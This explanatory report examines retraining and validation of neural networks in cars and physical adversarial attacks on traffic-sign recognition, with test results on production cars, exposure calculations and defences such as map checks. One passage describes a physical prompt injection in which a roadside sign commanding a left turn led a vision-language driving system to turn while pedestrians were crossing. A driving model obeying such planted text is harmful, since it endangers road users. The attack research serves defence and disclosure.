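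Other researchers have tried to automate the search for affected claims. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes tagging each piece of evidence so that a query shows what a change invalidates. Its example is the camera-based emergency brake of a factory vehicle. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 and found that these approaches tend to flag more of a safety case than a change affects. Safety engineers in industry still did the work by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes.

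For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests running targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the system after major ones. That is sensible for a new cable or a bug fix, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether a change to a neural network is minor.

### Recorded drives, simulation and silent running

A maker can test new weights on recorded drives, in simulation or in customers' cars. Replaying recordings is the cheapest option when the images already have labels. The old and new networks receive the same images, so engineers can compare their results sign by sign and find every negative flip in the recordings, meaning every sign that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

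However, a recording does not change in response to the new network's decisions. Suppose the network makes the car brake one second earlier than on the recorded drive, at 5 metres per second squared. After that second, the real car would be 2.5 metres behind its position in the recording, and every later image would show the view from the wrong place. This matters little for displaying a speed limit on the dashboard, but a lot for automatic braking. Recordings are also limited to situations that past cars encountered and saved, often with an older camera.

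In a simulation, the car's braking changes what its camera sees next. Engineers can also stage events that would be too dangerous on a road, such as a child running out from behind a bus. But a network may handle computer-generated images well and real ones badly, or the reverse. A million simulated passes do not justify the 3/n bound for real streets, because they test the network on the simulator's version of rain, dirt and glare. Engineers also have to think of a situation, or write a program that generates it, before they can test it.

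In silent parallel running, such as Tesla's shadow mode, customers' cars run the new network alongside the old one but use only the old one's output. This tests the new network with real cameras on current streets. If 100,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, together they pass 300,000 in less than eight hours, although many will be the same signs.

The cars have no correct answers to check against, so the maker mostly learns where the two networks disagree. Suppose the new network misses 100 signs out of 10 million, and the old one misses 60 of those 100. The disagreements reveal only 40 of the new network's misses, and the other 60 go unnoticed. Picardi and colleagues suggest other signs of an error, such as a pedestrian who vanishes from one image to the next, but these catch only some of the mistakes.

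Silent running cannot show how drivers would react to the new network's warnings, or what would happen after the network braked the car. It also needs a chip with room for two networks, so old cars whose chips are already full are the hardest to test this way.

### What the technical standards ask for

Several technical standards cover changes made after sale. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and they are separate from type approval, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle design meets the rules.

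ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case for automated vehicles. According to Cârlan and colleagues, both require the maker to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case. UL 4600 also requires this when the environment where the vehicle is meant to drive changes. Their review, which covered work published up to December 2020, found that neither standard offered a concrete technique for doing this. UL has since published a third edition of UL 4600.

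ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing is broken, for example because a camera fails to recognise an obstacle in low sun. Its guidance includes work during operation to "achieve and maintain" safety (ISO, 2022). The chapter on operation covers what makers should observe in the field and how they should evaluate and resolve problems. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that a maker can set the acceptable risk by comparison with a competent human driver or with the existing system.

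The most specific document on retraining is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. Its contents list includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument and a clause on "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it as requiring re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to service. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that makers may also have to adjust the safety requirements during operation if the AI system cannot meet them.

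A maker may wrongly leave a driver-assistance network out of this process because its hazards are rated low under ISO 26262. That standard rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well a driver can control it. A low rating calls only for ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of a car that mistakes a road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers hands-off driving there. This hazard gets the low rating partly because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, since people could be injured and the driver might not prevent it.

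Even a maker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to decide how many errors are acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the document assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into error limits for the network. The paper argues that no such limits are available for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask a human to take over when necessary. Showing that the stop-sign detector misses no more than one sign in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent signs, and showing that it misses no more than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

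## Do published attacks work on the cars people own?

In the first large test on production cars, 28 of 30 attempts to hide a road sign failed and the other two worked every time. In later tests, attacks with false signs succeeded far more often. Researchers usually measure an attack on a network they run themselves, and a high success rate there is a poor predictor of what a car's dashboard will show.

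A physical attack on traffic sign recognition can take three forms. A hiding attack keeps the car from reporting a real sign. An appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there, for example when the network classifies a pattern on a roadside poster as a speed limit. A misreading attack, such as the sticker in the first section that turned 50 into 80, makes the car report the wrong sign.

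### From the laboratory to a test track

According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Eykholt and colleagues were the first to study how well sign classifiers withstand physical attacks. Their method, RP2, computes a pattern of black and white stickers that makes a classifier misread the sign.

*Rogue Signs* (2018) reports early drive-by tests. The researchers mounted posters 76 centimetres square on a pole and drove towards them at about 16 km/h, starting 24 metres away, with a camera behind the windscreen. Altered traffic signs had the intended effect in 95.74% of the images in which the software detected a sign, and altered logos did so in 56.60%. But the researchers supplied both the camera and the recognition software, so they did not test a vision system built into a car.

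Attackers rarely have the weights of a production car's vision network. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an altered sign using an available network and uses it against the car's unknown one. This can work because networks trained on similar images tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that raises the score for "80" in one may raise it in another. It can fail if the pattern exploits a quirk of the network used to design it.

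An attack designed on one detector can fail on others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed an older attack pattern, designed on the detector YOLO v3, in 1,000 computer-edited scenes. YOLO v3 reported a false stop sign in 98.6% of them, but Faster R-CNN did so in only 20.4% and YOLO v5 in 0.5%.

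Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues carried out the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They worked at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, but knew nothing about the network in the test car. They trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and used those classifiers to design altered signs. They restricted the changes to shades of grey, which can look like wear or sun damage.

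The team expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool the car, so they filtered them before printing. They showed about 1,500 signs on a television screen, photographed them from various angles at 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The team chose a smaller set by hand, printed it at full size and placed it around a test track in the Negev desert.

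The researchers drove several laps in daylight at 30 to 70 km/h and read the car's sign-recognition output from its internal wiring. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. Some signs froze the recognition system for about a minute, which the researchers also counted as a success. If the car did not react to a sign, they counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable defence. The same result would count as a success in a test of attacks meant to hide signs from the car.

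The 40% applies only to signs that survived the filtering, so it isn't the share of all attack designs that work on a car. The filtering also shows that an attacker can do much of the trial and error cheaply, without the target car. But the result comes from one unnamed car, and the few other tests on commercial cars in the following years did not show how common the weakness was. The next section covers one of those tests, by the security company McAfee.

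### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars people own. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, they do not reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car.

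The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they left out and the many models they did not test.

The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had fooled unfamiliar networks in earlier physical tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). No code had been published, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They then repeated the original papers' tests. RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, SIB in 84.5%, compared with 60.5%, and FTE in 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

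The researchers designed each attack on two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were five functions to attack (one car had both). Three attacks, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond its normal detection distance, and drove past at 8 km/h (5 mph), three times for each combination. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every pass. The table gives the number of passes on which each attack hid the sign.

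| Attack and detector used to design it | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
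| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two successes in 30 is a success rate of 6.67%. Against unfamiliar networks, the original papers had reported rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. Those rates did not predict which attack would do best on the cars. FTE, which had the highest published rate, failed on all four cars, although its original paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. RP2, which had the lowest, hid Car 2's stop sign on every pass.

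Three passes per combination is a small sample. By the method in the previous section, three failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 63%, and three successes in a row rule out only rates below 37%. Wang and colleagues think more passes would have changed little, since a car gets many chances to detect the sign on each pass and the outcomes never varied. Thirty passes per sign would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the light would have changed in the meantime.

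### Cars that keep a sign in memory

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues discovered a design they call spatial memorization. A car with this design stores a sign and its position as soon as it detects the sign, and keeps them until it has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most after the object disappears.

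To test for it, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as if the sign were still there in every trial, while Car 1 never did.

The design suits the task. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, so the three cars that recognise speed limits display the new limit only as they pass the sign. A stop sign matters until the car reaches it, so Car 2 keeps displaying it until then, even if a lorry briefly blocks the view.

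Storing the signs a car detects also changes what an attack has to achieve. Suppose a hiding attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. It fools the network in 50% of the images but fails on every pass, because the car has already stored the sign. An appearing attack with the same pattern succeeds on every pass, because the car stores the false sign and then displays it.

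Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest time it needs to store a detection. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances to store the sign. If researchers divide the approach into n stretches, and the attack fools the network in a share fᵢ of the images in stretch i, the estimated success rates per pass are

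hiding: SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

appearing: SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

The symbol Π multiplies together the terms for all n stretches. The exponent m/n corrects for the difference between the number of stretches measured and the number of chances the car has.

In a simplified case, a car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack fools it half the time on each. Hiding a real sign requires fooling the car all five times, which happens in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of passes. Making a false sign appear requires fooling it at least once, which happens in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of passes. A paper that reported only the share of images fooled would give 50% for both attacks.

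Like the successive test images in the previous section, real chances are not independent. If all five always had the same outcome, each attack would succeed on half the passes. The true gap between hiding and appearing attacks is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 3% and 97%.

The formula also suggests that testing at low speed made it harder for attacks to hide a sign. A car that detects a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it has about 22 chances to do so at 8 km/h, but only about three at 56 km/h. An attack that fools the network 80% of the time would succeed on less than 1% of passes at the lower speed and on about half at the higher one. Two attacks kept the stop sign hidden from Car 2 even at the lower speed, so those results are more worrying than the average of 6.67% suggests.

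Next, the researchers recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on research networks. They measured printed stop signs outdoors at up to 30 metres and averaged the formula over speeds of 40 to 56 km/h and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Images fooled, network used for the design | Estimated success per pass | Images fooled, six other networks | Estimated success per pass |
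|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's 6.6% is mostly due to its poor results at close range. It fooled the network it was designed to attack in nearly every image taken from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres, where the car would probably have stored the sign.

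For appearing attacks, the estimates go up instead of down. The version of SIB that creates a false stop sign has an estimated success rate per pass, using the formula, of 87.6% on the network used for its design and 64.2% on the others. In another comparison, a refinement meant to make false signs work at more distances raised the share of images in which the attack worked by 22 percentage points, but it raised the estimated success per pass only from 98.2% to 100%, so the simpler design was already enough.

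Spatial memorization cannot fully explain the 28 failures. Car 1 has no such memory, yet its stop-sign function resisted all six attacks, while two attacks succeeded against the stop-sign function in Car 2, which does have it. Wang and colleagues call the design one possible major factor. They speculate that Car 2 was so vulnerable because its maker may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer networks.

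The study leaves out misreading attacks, like the sticker that makes a car read 50 as 80. Whether those work depends largely on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the sticker has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the sticker has to work close up, where the sign looks largest and is easiest to read.

### Tests since 2025

Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks on two production cars from leading brands. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce patterns that look like graffiti or a logo but that a network classifies as a road sign. On a sunny afternoon, they placed the pattern either in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays. Between passes, they drove away from the site to clear the car's memory.

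The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of the passes, showing a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one of the cars, a warning of children crossing. This agrees with the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the patterns for a real sign and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so the posters are conspicuous to some people.

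All the passes were in sunshine. In separate recordings that the researchers ran through their own detector, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of the images on a sunny day but 47.8% at night. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of the images in both conditions.

The researchers also tested defences that a maker might add to the software. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of the real signs. With NAPGuard, the detector found 97% of the real signs, but 83% of the attacks still succeeded.

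Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, used the car's own headlights in their attack. They put patches of retroreflective material, the kind used in safety vests, on signs, and the patches become bright when the headlights shine on them. By day, a sign with a patch looks almost as ordinary to people as one without. The team tested two production systems, including the one in a 2024 Toyota Yaris, and reports a 60% success rate on a commercial system in driving tests. In a wider set of moving tests, from 35 metres away, the rate was at least 93.4%.

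The table brings together the tests on production cars.

| Attack | Cars | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered speed-limit signs, 2019 | One, unnamed | Test track, daylight, 30–70 km/h | About 40% of the preselected signs worked |
| Stickers that hide signs, 2024 | Four, model years 2023 and 2024 | Parking roof, sun, 8 km/h | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Patterns that create false signs, 2025 | Two, unnamed | Sunny afternoon, ten passes per scenario | 97% of passes |
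| Patches lit by headlights, 2025 | Two systems, one in a 2024 Toyota Yaris | Driving tests | 60% on a commercial system |

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report the software version of the cars they tested. Two cars of the same model year can run different networks if only one has been updated, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether these weaknesses still exist. The last three tests in the table share a co-author, Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, whose group has done most of the recent work on production cars. Replication by other groups would make its results more certain.

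Several other attacks have high success rates but no results from a production car's own software. In *ITPATCH* (2024), Yuan, Li and colleagues painted signs with fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and they report 98.31% success in low light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses light that people cannot see but many cameras record. The researchers tested only open-source networks, and told Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and others what they found.

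In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a real car by using footage from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They filmed a parked Honda Civic for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them flashing. Detectors recognised the car with confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights flashed, the confidence of three detectors fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4, low enough for software to discard the detection.

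The detectors were open-source, because the team had no access to Tesla's. The paper cites 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, but it does not show that flashing lights caused them. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to such lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but said its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws, does not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

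Projected images have fooled production systems too. In 2020, a team led by Ben Nassi, who also worked on *PaniCar*, showed that an image projected for a fraction of a second could fool the driver assistance in a Tesla Model X.

Some newer attacks use written text. They work on large models that process both images and language, because these models may treat words in the scene as instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), a research driving system decided to brake for pedestrians, but when the researchers added a sign with a command to turn left, it chose to turn even though people were crossing. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked. The Decoder reports that the physical tests used a robotic vehicle.

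The tests in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also involved a small vehicle, at distances of 1 to 5 metres. The attacks succeeded less often at longer distances because the text became too small to read. A network that only sorts signs into a fixed list of types cannot follow a written command, so these attacks matter little for most cars on the road today. They could matter more as carmakers add language models.

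### Is the danger exaggerated?

Much of the evidence suggests that drivers have little reason to worry about altered signs. Most hiding attacks failed on the cars in the largest test, and the successful appearing attacks changed what a display showed, which a driver can ignore. By contrast, nobody at the roadside compares a number-plate reader's output with the scene. A vandal can also simply steal a stop sign, which endangers every driver at the junction and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

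Some systems also check the camera against other information. According to The Drive, Mobileye's full system compares camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and follows the majority. It also uses maps built from other cars' journeys, and gives less weight to a sign that looks new and that other cars did not obey.

The majority vote helps with obstacles but much less with signs, because radar cannot read the number on a sign. The map is more useful, since a 5 km/h limit on a motorway would stand out, but a genuine sign at new roadworks would look equally suspicious at first. Many cars may lack such checks. Wang and colleagues looked through the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found only the camera mentioned as a source of sign information.

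The maker of Car 2 has reason to worry despite the low average across all four cars, because two of the six designs that Wang and colleagues tried on the car's stop-sign function worked. Every car with the same camera and network is likely to share the weakness, and an attacker can rent one and try designs until one works. If 10,000 cars a day pass a junction and 2% of them are the vulnerable model, a sticker that always works would hide the sign from the software of 200 cars a day until somebody noticed it.

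The harm from a misread sign depends on what the car does with the reading. If the car only displays a symbol, a driver whose car misses a stop sign doesn't get a reminder. If cruise control adopts the displayed limit, a false 5 km/h sign could make the car slow down sharply in fast traffic. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where an automated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs. None of the table's sign tests on production cars measured braking.

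A few reliable failures are therefore enough to justify fixing the affected model, but they do not show that sign recognition is generally easy to defeat. There is more reason for concern about false signs than hidden ones, and there would be more still if someone reproduced the 97% result at ordinary traffic speeds, in bad weather and on named software versions.

Nobody appears to have documented a malicious use of an adversarial sign against cars on a public road, and the crashes cited in *PaniCar* were not attacks. But such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because sign recognition also makes ordinary mistakes. A driver who sees 80 on the dashboard in a 50 zone would probably blame the car, and unless the car had saved the image, nobody could later tell whether a sticker had caused the error.

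## How long does a known attack stay usable, and what shortens that time?

An attack on a neural network works as long as cars on the road still use the same weights. Makers normally patch published flaws in ordinary software, but after the best-documented attack on a production car's sign recognition, neither the carmaker nor the camera supplier announced a patch.

### A strip of tape on a 35 mph sign

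McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack that the company's researchers had worked on for 18 months. They first designed stickers that made their own webcam-based sign classifier read a 35 mph speed-limit sign as 45. They then tested altered signs on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. Although the researchers had no access to the chip's neural network, their stickers soon made it read 35 as 85.

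Next, the researchers removed stickers to find out when the attack would fail. It still worked with a single piece of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, on the "3". According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), they tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various stickers, and the single piece of tape fooled the camera in 25 of 43 trials, or 58%. With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 43% and 72%.

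The false reading affected the car's speed because a function Tesla added in 2014 let the cruise control adopt the limit from the sign. The driver had to double-tap the cruise-control lever after the camera had read the sign. If the camera had misread it, the cruise control always took 85 mph as its target and the car accelerated. McAfee's driver braked at about 50 mph. Stumpf (2020) points out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the cruise control would still have slowed down for a car in front.

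McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, more than four months before it published the attack on 19 February 2020. Both companies welcomed the research, but neither mentioned a plan to fix the existing platform. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware.

Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool human drivers, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not for autonomous driving (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). It said autonomous vehicles would not depend on cameras alone, because shared maps and other technologies would check the camera's readings.

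Mobileye's claim about human drivers is hard to judge because nobody reports a test of how people read the taped sign. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't notice the tape, which could mean that they read it as 35. Even a driver who read 85 would probably doubt it on an ordinary street. Mobileye's account of the camera's purpose is fair, but Tesla's cruise control used the reading to set the car's speed, and a driver might not notice the wrong target speed until the car accelerated.

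McAfee also tried the attack on one 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and it failed, though McAfee called its testing "very limited". Even ten failures in a row would rule out only success rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. Mobileye said its newer cameras could handle such signs.

### What became of the cars

Tesla used the EyeQ3 in cars built from September 2014 to October 2016. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report on a fatal crash, counts 43,781 Model S and Model X cars of model years 2014 to 2016. Stumpf estimated in 2020 that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all brands contained the chip. He found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on the other brands, which included Audi, Mazda and Nissan. Their software may respond differently to a sign reading, even with the same chip.

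Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research team, told MIT Technology Review that owners could not upgrade these Teslas to newer hardware. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye appears to have announced a fix for the sign reading since then.

Tesla kept changing the cars' software, however. In December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, its lane-keeping function. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) lists Model S cars built from October 2012 and Model X cars built from September 2015, so the recall included cars with the EyeQ3. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added warnings and checks on the driver's attention, which varied with the car's hardware.

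That recall, which did not concern road signs, indicates that Tesla could still change ordinary code in these cars four years after McAfee's warning, even if it could not retrain Mobileye's network. Tesla could therefore probably have limited the speeds that the cruise control accepts from the camera. It is not publicly known whether it did.

### Calculating exposure

One way to measure how long an attack stays usable is to add up the vulnerable vehicles on the road in each year:

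E = N · Σ sₜ · uₜ

N is the number of vehicles sold, sₜ is the average share of them still on the road in year t, and uₜ is the share of those still unpatched. E is in vehicle-years, so 1,000 vulnerable cars on the road for two years add 2,000 to E.

Suppose an attack is known from the day the cars are sold, and owners scrap 5% of the remaining cars each year. On average, 97.5% of the cars are on the road during the first year, 92.6% during the second and 88.0% during the third. If no patch ever comes, each car sold adds

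0.975 + 0.926 + 0.880 + … = 0.975 / 0.05 = 19.5 years

If a patch reaches 90% of the cars after one year, the first year still counts in full, but only a tenth of the later exposure remains:

0.975 + 0.1 × 18.525 ≈ 2.8 years

About two-thirds of those 2.8 years come from the 10% of cars that never get the patch. The table varies the timing of the patch and the share of cars it reaches.

| Patch | Exposure per car sold |
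|---|---|
| None | 19.5 years |
| Reaches 50% of cars after one year | 10.2 years |
| Reaches 90% after five years | 5.9 years |
| Reaches 90% after one year | 2.8 years |
| Reaches 90% after three months | 2.2 years |
| Reaches 99% after one year | 1.2 years |

Releasing the patch nine months earlier shortens the time the attack stays usable by 0.7 years per car, while raising the share of cars patched from 90% to 99% shortens it by 1.7 years. A maker that has already patched most of its cars within a year therefore gains more by finding the unpatched ones, for instance at a workshop visit, than it would have gained by releasing the patch sooner.

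A scrappage rate of 5% a year gives an average life within the 18 to 22 years estimated for American cars in the first section. But a constant rate would leave 13% of the cars on the road after 40 years, which is far too many, because owners scrap few young cars and many old ones. If an attack becomes known when the cars are ten years old, they have perhaps ten years left on average.

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) that people replace phones and laptops after perhaps five years, while cars have a dozen or two years left with obsolete computers. By the same formula, a phone used for five years without a patch adds five years of exposure.

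NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives Tesla's quarterly counts of cars that received the over-the-air update for the Autosteer recall. By March 2024, less than four months after Tesla began releasing it, the update had reached 89.7% of the recalled cars. That share rose to 97.6% by September 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. If a patch for a sign attack spread at that rate, and the last 1.2% of cars never received it, exposure after the release would average about 0.6 years per car.

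The report doesn't separate the figures by hardware, so the update rate may be lower for old cars. It also lists no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible for 2 million cars over two years. Some of the 23,728 cars without the update may no longer exist.

The formula also gives a rough figure for the McAfee case, assuming that the 43,781 American cars were built around October 2015 on average, that owners scrapped 5% a year, and that Tesla made no relevant change. On these assumptions, about 35,700 of the cars were on the road when McAfee informed Tesla, and about 25,000 will be left at the end of 2026. Their total exposure between those dates is about 215,000 vehicle-years.

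Harm can occur only when a vulnerable car meets an altered sign while the driver is using the function. Suppose each car passes one taped 35 mph sign in 1,000 years of driving, the tape works 58% of the time, and one driver in ten engages the cruise control just afterwards. Those 215,000 vehicle-years of exposure would then include about 12 cases of unwanted acceleration. The rate of passing taped signs and the share of drivers engaging cruise control are invented for illustration.

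### What ends exposure early, or brings it back

A road crew can end an attack at one place by removing the tape, but the cars remain vulnerable to the next taped sign. Exporting the cars to a country with different signs can end their exposure to this attack, since the tape is designed for American "35" signs, which that country doesn't use. A national road authority could change the typeface on its signs, but this would take years and could cause new misreadings in every car trained on the old typeface.

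The supplier can also replace the sign-reading software. Mobileye has done this for some cars, to help carmakers meet European rules on speed assistance. The update works in cars with its EyeQ4 or EyeQ6 chips and needs no new hardware, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Mobileye launches first camera only ISA to meet new EU regs*, which does not mention the EyeQ3. Mobileye also says it will continue developing the system to recognise new signs over the next 14 years. That promise does not cover attacks, but a network that resists them could be delivered in the same way.

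Exposure can also rise again after it has fallen. McAfee found in early 2020 that the newest Teslas did not seem to read speed-limit signs, so tape on a sign could not affect them. The Verge's *Tesla rolls out software update* reported that an August 2020 update let the cars read these signs with their cameras, display the limit and use it for speed warnings. Attackers could then try altering signs again, though the old tape may not have fooled the new network.

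An update to ordinary code can make an existing weakness more serious without changing the neural network. In Teslas, a misread sign affected only the dashboard display until the company connected sign reading to the cruise control, which meant a misreading could change the car's speed.

A patched car can become vulnerable again in several ways:

- The maker withdraws a faulty update and reinstalls the previous network.
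- A workshop replaces a broken camera with a used one from a scrapped car, and nobody updates its software.
- The maker retrains the network to read a new sign and loses some of its resistance to attack without noticing.
- An attacker designs a different sticker that fools the patched network.

The count of patched cars starts again with each new sticker, because the patched network does not protect against it. A maker that tests only the published sticker could therefore report that it has patched 99% of its cars while nearly all of them remain vulnerable to a slightly different one.

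### Checking the camera against a map

Some protective measures need no new weights, because they change what the car does with the network's output. The simplest is to compare each sign reading with the limit in a stored map and accept it only if the two are close:

|v_camera − v_map| ≤ Δ

If the allowed difference Δ is 20 mph and the map gives 35, the car rejects a reading of 85. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computing power, but the map takes up storage and has to be kept current, sometimes through a paid data plan. If the car has no map, an update may not be able to add one.

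The check would miss smaller changes, such as the one from 35 to 45 that McAfee produced with stickers in the laboratory. It also rejects correct readings when the map is out of date, such as a lower limit at new roadworks. The maker can avoid this by accepting every lower limit and checking only higher ones, but then the system would accept a false 5 km/h sign like the ones Ma and colleagues used.

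No published road test appears to measure how many sign attacks a map check stops. In 2020 Mobileye named shared maps as a safeguard for autonomous vehicles, but it later promoted its camera-only speed assistance as more reliable than a camera combined with a low-resolution map. The two claims concern different maps and products, and Mobileye was selling the product it praised. Still, an inaccurate map adds errors in everyday driving, while the attacks it could prevent are rare.

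### Requiring two sensors to agree

A car can check its camera's obstacle detections against radar. According to NHTSA's 2017 report, automatic emergency braking in 2014–2016 Teslas activated only if the camera and radar both detected a threat.

Requiring the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of situations, and their errors are independent, both do so in 0.01%. An attacker who paints a false obstacle on the road would have to deceive the radar too. But the car also misses more real obstacles. If the camera detects 95% of them and the radar 90%, both detect only 85.5%. To hide an obstacle from such a system, an attacker needs to fool only one of the two sensors. If the car instead brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it detects 99.5%, but an attacker can create a false obstacle by fooling one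 sensor.

These figures assume that the sensors fail in different situations. In May 2016, a Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry trailer crossing a highway in Florida without braking or warning the driver, who died. According to NHTSA, the network on the EyeQ3 had been trained to recognise vehicles from behind, so it was not meant to detect the side of a trailer. The radar system was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A rule requiring detection by only one sensor would probably not have helped, because the system was not designed for crossing traffic. NHTSA found no defect, since none of the carmakers and suppliers it asked had designed emergency braking of that period for such crashes.

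Combining the outputs takes little computing if the car already has both sensors. A car without radar would need new hardware, and even then the radar could not read the number on a sign.

### Plausibility limits

Ordinary code can reject very unlikely readings, even without a map. The only road in the United States with an 85 mph limit is a toll road in Texas, about 40 miles long. A cruise control that ignored any camera reading above 80 would have defeated McAfee's tape completely and affected ordinary drivers only on that road. The check takes almost no computing.

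Such a rule blocks only one specific misreading. If different tape could make the camera read 75, the cruise control would still accept it. The maker could also program the car to ignore large increases, for example any sign that raises the limit by more than 25 mph. But real limits do rise that much where a driver leaves a town or joins a motorway, so the car would wrongly ignore more genuine signs.

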